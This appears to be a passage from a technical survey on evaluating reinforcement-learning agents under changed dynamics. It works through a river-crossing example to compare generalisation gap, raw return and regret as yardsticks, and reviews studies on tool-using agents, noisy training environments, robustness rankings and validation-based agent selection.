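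Across ten algorithms, agents with fewer violations generally solved more unseen tasks. Subramanian and colleagues call this correlation strong but do not give a coefficient. Some methods designed for generalisation had few violations when there were no obstacles. With obstacles, most algorithms did badly, and in some runs more than 90 per cent of steps were violations.

Some of this agreement is built into the method. Every step after a collision counts as a violation, so an agent that crashes early both fails the task and gets a high violation rate. The mathematical guarantee also covers only the demonstrations. On unseen tasks, the network has to extrapolate too, so an apparent violation may be the network's mistake. The method still has to run the agent on every test task, which shows directly whether the agent succeeded. The certificate is therefore probably more useful for locating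 errors than for ranking agents.

The transition function never changes, so a low violation rate is not evidence that an agent can handle new dynamics. If the transition function did change, the certificate could count good decisions as violations. Suppose all the demonstrations cross a dry bridge, so the certificate's value falls along that route. If the bridge were icy, an agent that sensibly took the detour could accumulate violations.

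### Tools that change their behaviour

When a language model uses software tools, its actions include calls to those tools, and the transition function includes how the tools respond. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tests what happens when these responses change after training. A tool might return an error or nothing, or redirect the agent to a different value or tool. The paper compares agents trained to imitate examples with agents trained by reinforcement learning.

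After redirections, the agents trained by imitation tended to keep to their learned sequence of calls, whereas those trained by reinforcement learning adapted. Both kinds did worse when a tool returned nothing. When a tool failed completely, neither kind was good at refusing to continue, and the agents trained by imitation almost never refused. The patterns were the same when the researchers replaced a simulated distance calculator with a real driving-distance service and retrained the agents.

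The empty response may be harder than the redirection because it is ambiguous. A redirection shows the agent that something has changed and what to do about it. An empty response could mean that the tool is broken or that there is nothing to report, and the best next action may depend on which is true.

Renaming a tool is less clearly a change in the transition function. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaces the names of tools and actions with synonyms and treats the dynamics as unchanged. This is correct if an action is the use of a tool, but if an action is a piece of text, the dynamics have changed, because the old name no longer has the same effect. Under either definition, the agent can see the change because its instructions list the new names.

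*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) gives the example of a weather agent that fails when its forecast tool is renamed or when a cheaper equivalent becomes available. The second change adds an action, which the contextual MDP doesn't allow because its set of actions is fixed. Controllable tests could separate these cases. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ProEvolve, a framework that makes programmed changes to an environment's data and tools. With this kind of control, a researcher could change a tool's name in one test and its behaviour in another.

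### The mix of variants

Two benchmarks can contain the same variants in different proportions and rank the same agents differently. Suppose a fraction q of the bridges in a test set are icy. An agent that always takes the bridge then has an average return of

0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.9 − 0.7q

The detour always earns 0.6, so the bridge is better only if q is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The bridge earns 0.62 when 40 per cent of bridges are icy and 0.585 when 45 per cent are.

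Random sampling can also reverse the ranking. If 40 per cent of all bridges are icy and a researcher draws 15 at random, the sample will contain seven or more icy ones about 39 per cent of the time, and the detour will then appear better. With a sample of 1,000 bridges, the chance of the wrong ranking is about 3 per cent.

Researchers who can control the variants can avoid this sampling error by fixing the proportion of each, ideally to match the conditions in which the agent will work. Reporting the return for each variant is even better. If crossing the bridge earns a return of 0.9 when it is dry and 0.2 when it is icy, readers can calculate the average for their own river from how often ice forms there. Returns are difficult to report this way on a seed-generated benchmark if nobody knows which levels contain ice.

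The mix of variants can reverse the ranking of two agents only if each does better than the other in at least one variant. An agent that can see the surface, and takes the bridge only when it is dry, does at least as well as the other two in every variant, so it can't rank below them in any mix.

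## What a test score should be compared with

Even an agent that sees the surface and always makes the right choice earns a lower return on icy bridges than on dry ones, 0.60 against 0.90, because ice makes the river harder to cross. An agent that makes bad decisions on ice also earns less there. When the transition function changes, a fall in return can therefore come from a harder task, bad decisions, or both. This problem doesn't arise when variants differ only in their colours and the agent can still work out the state, because the best achievable return then stays the same.

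Write J*(c) for the best return achievable in variant c, so that an agent's regret in c is J*(c) − J(π,c). With one training variant and one test variant, the generalisation gap is then

GenGap(π) = [J*(train) − J*(test)] + [regret(test) − regret(train)]

The difference between the best returns measures how much harder the test variant is, and it is the same for every agent. The difference between the regrets measures how much further this agent falls short of the best return in the test than in training. The gap is the sum of the two, so a reader can't work out either one from the gap alone.

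Researchers can compare a test score with at least four things.

| Yardstick | What it needs | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | returns on the training and test variants | the variants differ in difficulty, or the agent did badly in training |
| Raw test return | returns on the test variants | one compares scores from variants with different best returns |
| Regret | the best achievable return in each variant | the best return is unknown, or reaching it takes information the agent lacks |
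| An agent trained on the test variant | the means to train there | that agent has not learned the best policy |

### The four yardsticks at the river

Suppose the training bridge is dry and the test bridge is icy. The best possible return is 0.90 in training and 0.60 in the test, so the difference in difficulty alone contributes 0.30 to every policy's gap between training and test returns.

| Policy | Return when dry | Return when icy | Gap | Regret when dry | Regret when icy |
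|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the bridge | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Always take the detour | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between them | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Test, then bridge if dry and detour if icy | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| See the surface, then bridge if dry and detour if icy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The policy of always taking the bridge has a gap of 0.70, but bad decisions account for only 0.40 of it. Always taking the detour has a gap of zero, because the 0.30 it wastes in training cancels out the extra difficulty of the test. A gap of zero therefore doesn't mean an agent behaves well everywhere. An agent trained properly on dry bridges would be unlikely to learn the detour policy, but one trained on icy bridges would learn it. If researchers then tested that agent on a dry bridge, they would again find a gap of zero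 and might not notice that it was giving up a third of the available return.

The coin-tossing policy has learned nothing and so can't have overfitted, yet its gap is 0.35. On Procgen, a random agent's gap is close to zero because the training and test levels come from the same generator and are about equally hard on average. When the dynamics change, training and test may not be equally hard. Reporting a random policy's gap alongside the agent's is a simple way to check. The random policy's test return is also a useful lower reference point for the agent's. On ice, the random policy earns 0.40, twice as much as the policy that always takes the bridge.

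Raw test return avoids most of these problems when the aim is to compare agents on the same variants in the same proportions. J* is then the same for every agent, so average return and average regret rank them in the same order. Raw return is less useful for finding which variants an agent handles badly. The coin-tossing policy gets a higher return on dry bridges than the detour policy gets on icy ones, although the detour is the best possible choice on ice. The two measures can also give different worst-case rankings. The detour has the highest minimum return of the policies that can't see the surface, but its largest regret is 0.30, while the testing policy's is 0.05.

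### Finding the best achievable return

Regret is easy to calculate in the river example because one can list all the policies. For a simulated robot, nobody knows the best possible return. It is at least as high as the return of the best known policy, so subtracting the agent's return from that policy's return gives a lower limit on the agent's regret. If the best known policy on ice were the one that tests first, which earns 0.55, the calculated regret of always taking the bridge would be 0.35 instead of 0.40. The calculated regret of taking the detour would be −0.05, and the negative value would show that testing first was not the best policy.

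*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) faces this problem when generating training environments. The exact value of the agent's policy is usually unknown too, so the method must use a learned estimate. The estimated best return may then exceed what any policy can achieve, which makes the regret look too large. Relying on fewer steps of experience makes this less likely, but can make the estimate too low.

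A researcher also has to decide what information the best policy has. Regret against the best policy for each variant assumes that this policy has been told the variant. An agent that has to test the surface first therefore has a regret of 0.05 on either kind of bridge, even if it acts as well as it can. A fairer standard for this agent is the best average return possible with the same information. On an even mix of bridges, that is 0.70, which the testing policy achieves.

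If the environment keeps changing while the agent learns, the standard has to change as well. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, includes a theoretical analysis of "dynamic regret", which adds up the shortfall over K episodes:

DynReg(K) = Σ [V*ₖ − Vₖ], with the sum running over the episodes k = 1 to K

Here Vₖ is the expected return of the agent's policy in episode k, and V*ₖ is the expected return of the best policy for that episode. Both include a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. Over five dry and five icy episodes, the dynamic regret is 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 for always taking the detour and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for always taking the bridge. The paper's theorem guarantees that the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero only if the total change grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Under faster change, an agent may have high regret simply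 because what it learned is out of date.

### Agents that do better without training on the test environment

A common substitute for the best policy is another agent trained on the test variant itself. Witty and colleagues did this to check that their edited Amidar games were still playable. In the river example, an agent trained on ice should learn to take the detour. It would then score 0.60, which is 0.40 more than the agent that always takes the bridge, and this difference is exactly the bridge agent's regret. The score of an agent trained on the test variant is not necessarily an upper limit, however.

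Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, report cases in which other agents exceeded it. They ask whether someone preparing for an outdoor tennis match should practise outdoors in the wind or indoors, where it is easier to master the basic strokes. To study the question, they wrote small grid versions of three Atari games, Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and listed every state, so that they could calculate the transition function exactly and add noise to it:

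T_δ(s′|s,a) = [|S| · T(s′|s,a) + δ(s′)] / [|S| + Σ δ]

|S| is the number of states, and each δ(s′) is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0. Its standard deviation is 0.1 in the low-noise setting and 0.5 in the high-noise setting. The sum runs over all next states. With this noise, the game can jump to states that the normal rules make impossible. The formula can also produce negative values, which aren't valid probabilities. If one sets these to zero, such jumps occur on about 4 per cent of moves with low noise and 17 per cent with high noise.

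The researchers drew new noise before every game. An agent that trains "on the test environment" therefore trains on transition functions from the same distribution as the test, but not on the exact ones it will face. In contextual MDP terms, each game has a new hidden context.

Bono and colleagues created 60 game variants, 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. The variants differ in board layout, noise level (including no noise) and rules, such as whether ghosts chase Pac-Man or teleport. The agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two standard algorithms, which in this study stored one value for each state-action pair in a table. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents per condition.

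On the largest Pac-Man board, agents trained without noise did better than those trained with noise, even though the tests were noisy. This held for both algorithms, both noise levels and two methods of exploration, and the difference lasted until the end of training. In the Pong and Breakout comparisons, agents trained without noise did at least as well as the others. Changes to the rules produced the same effect. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

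The effect does not hold in every case. On the smallest Pac-Man board with random ghosts, for example, the agents that trained with noise did better. The reported differences are statistically significant, but with 500 agents per condition even a small difference would be, so the size of each difference matters as well as its significance.

### Why might easier training help?

To explain these results, Bono and colleagues calculated, for each pair of agents, the percentage of state-action pairs that only one of the two had tried. On average, this percentage was higher where training with noise gave the better result than where training without noise did at least as well. In *Look Around!*, an earlier version of the paper, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) claimed more specifically that the agents trained with noise did better only where they had explored a significantly larger set of state-action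 pairs.

The paper also reports correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the difference in reward. The 2025 version defines the difference in reward as the noise-free agent's reward minus the other agent's, so a positive correlation would mean the opposite of the stated conclusion. The comparison of averages supports the conclusion, which suggests that the subtraction is the wrong way round. Either way, the correlations are modest, and the researchers did not change the agents' exploration to test whether the rewards would also change.

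Similar exploration could explain why training without noise does no harm, but it doesn't explain why it helps. One possible reason is that noise makes the training experience less reliable. Suppose agents at the river can try the bridge only three times, and afterwards use it if it held at least twice. An icy bridge holds with probability 0.2, so about 10 per cent of the agents trained on it wrongly learn to use it. The average return of all agents trained on ice is therefore about 0.56. Agents trained on a bridge that always collapses do better on ice, earning 0.60, because they all learn to take the detour. With enough attempts, the agents trained on ice would catch up.

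No policy can beat the best policy for the test environment, so Bono and colleagues' result must come from agents that had not found that policy. The agents' learning curves had levelled off, but an agent can stop improving before it reaches the best policy. The games are also small, and most of the results come from tabular agents, which can't apply what they learn in one state to another. Bono and colleagues ran some experiments with neural networks but leave open whether their conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning.

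Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks to compare training on one version of a task with training on varied versions. Their results did not support a general advantage for either. They trained a simulated walker using PPO and tested it with different masses, friction, gravity and wind. Agents trained only on the default walker had an average return of 3,229, and agents trained on the same range of variants as in the test averaged 2,985. Results varied too much between runs for this difference to be clear evidence for either kind of training. However, when the test involved random errors in the robot's motors, training with such errors raised the test return from 2,096 to 3,044.

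The score of an agent trained on the test variant is useful for comparison, but it is not an upper limit. Researchers can better estimate the best return by training several algorithms on the test variant, also testing agents trained on other variants, and taking the highest score. Testing the highest-scoring policy again on new episodes helps show whether its score was due to luck.

### Do rankings survive a change of dynamics?

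The ranking of agents can reverse between training and the test, which makes the choice of what to compare a test score with matter more. At the river, among the policies that can't see the surface, always taking the bridge is best when it is dry and worst when it is icy, and the opposite is true of always taking the detour.

Zhao and colleagues looked for such reversals in five simulated control tasks. They compared seven versions of PPO, with changes such as smaller networks or a reward for varied actions. For each version they calculated the training return and a test score that combined returns at several strengths of disturbance. The table shows the correlation between the two, rounded to two decimal places.

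| Task | Noisy observations | Noisy actions | Physics varying at every step | New physics, fixed for the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | −0.76 | −0.72 | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| Hopper | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.95 | −0.84 | −0.05 | −0.48 |
| Pendulum | −0.13 | −0.58 | −0.67 | −0.63 |
| Double pendulum | −0.03 | −0.73 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Eighteen of the 20 correlations are negative, so the versions with higher training returns tended to be less robust. Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers who choose algorithms by training return will often pick the least robust one. That conclusion seems too strong for changes in physics. With only seven points, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Only three of the 20 are, all for noisy observations or actions. The 20 results are also not independent, because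 all the results in a row come from the same seven versions. Many of these versions include changes that Zhao and colleagues chose because they might improve generalisation, and such changes can lower the training return. A set of algorithms without this trade-off might show a different pattern.

In one comparison of PPO, TRPO and DDPG, TRPO was usually the most robust on the walker, but no algorithm was consistently the most robust across tasks and disturbances. A ranking of algorithms from one changed environment may therefore not hold in another.

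The domain randomisation experiments by Hamed and colleagues use a more varied set of algorithms: PPO, SAC, which reuses stored experience, and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. No algorithm had a consistent advantage, although TD-MPC2 might be expected to lose the most performance when the dynamics change, because it plans with a model of the old ones. The order of the algorithms still varied from task to task, so this is not evidence that rankings stay the same.

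Hamed and colleagues report that the ranking of algorithms changes depending on whether training is measured in interactions with the simulator or in hours. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions than PPO. PPO often reached a good policy in fewer hours, because it ran 2,048 copies of the environment at once while the other two used their standard set-ups with one. Researchers who give each algorithm the same number of interactions may therefore choose a different one from researchers who give each the same amount of time, even if the dynamics stay the same.

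### Choosing agents with validation variants

Training return can be a poor guide for selecting agents, so researchers can instead use scores on a third set of variants, the validation set. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training and test scores rose together at first, but the test score later fell as training continued. In such cases, researchers can use validation scores to decide when to stop training.

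Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, take this further. They consider cases where developers can train on one variant but receive only a score from the others. For example, a client might let an automated security tester run on its private network and report the result without revealing what happened. Their method, GERS, works in rounds:

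1. Generate 60 altered reward functions, each adding a different weighted sum of the state and action variables to the original reward.
2. Train one copy of the current agent with each reward function, always on the default variant.
3. Score the 60 agents on 25 validation variants, using the original reward.
4. Start the next round from the agent with the highest score, and use all the scores to generate better reward functions.

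In four simulated control tasks, the researchers made validation variants by multiplying two physical properties, such as mass and friction, by factors between 0.1 and 3. They then tested the final agents on 100 new variants from the same range. They compared GERS with PPO trained only on the default variant, and with domain randomisation, which trained directly on the default and validation variants. The table gives average test returns over five runs.

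| Task | PPO, default variant only | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS had a higher average than plain PPO in every task, but none of the differences was significant after correction for eight comparisons. This is weaker evidence against the method than it sounds, because the experiment was too small for any difference to be significant, however large. With five runs of each method, the smallest p-value the test can produce is 2/252, or about 0.0079, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. The pendulum and Hopper results reached that minimum, which means that every GERS run beat every PPO run in those tasks.

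The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. Over the full 100 rounds, GERS trains 6,000 agents for about 490 million steps in total, compared with 30 million for plain PPO, and repeatedly selects the best. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the altered rewards from that of choosing among so many agents. Running the same procedure with the original reward would separate the two. If the results were just as good, the improvement would come from selecting agents by validation score, and the new reward functions would be unnecessary.

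The highest validation score also tends to overestimate the selected agent's future performance. Suppose 60 agents are equally good, with a true average return of 0.50, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 60 scores will then be about 0.62 on average. Usaratniwart and colleagues reduced this bias by changing the starting states in every round, and avoided it in their final results by using separate test variants. If the test variants are used to select the agent, its test score will have the same bias, even if the agent never trained on them, because the selection used information about them.

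Validation variants also only show how well an agent handles dynamics like their own. When Usaratniwart and colleagues raised one of two physical properties above the validation range, to as much as 4.5 times its default, GERS agents still did well in most tasks, but performance fell sharply when both were raised together. In the river example, a validation set of dry bridges would select the policy that always takes the bridge, with a score of 0.90. If a fifth of the validation bridges were icy, the testing policy would score higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.76.
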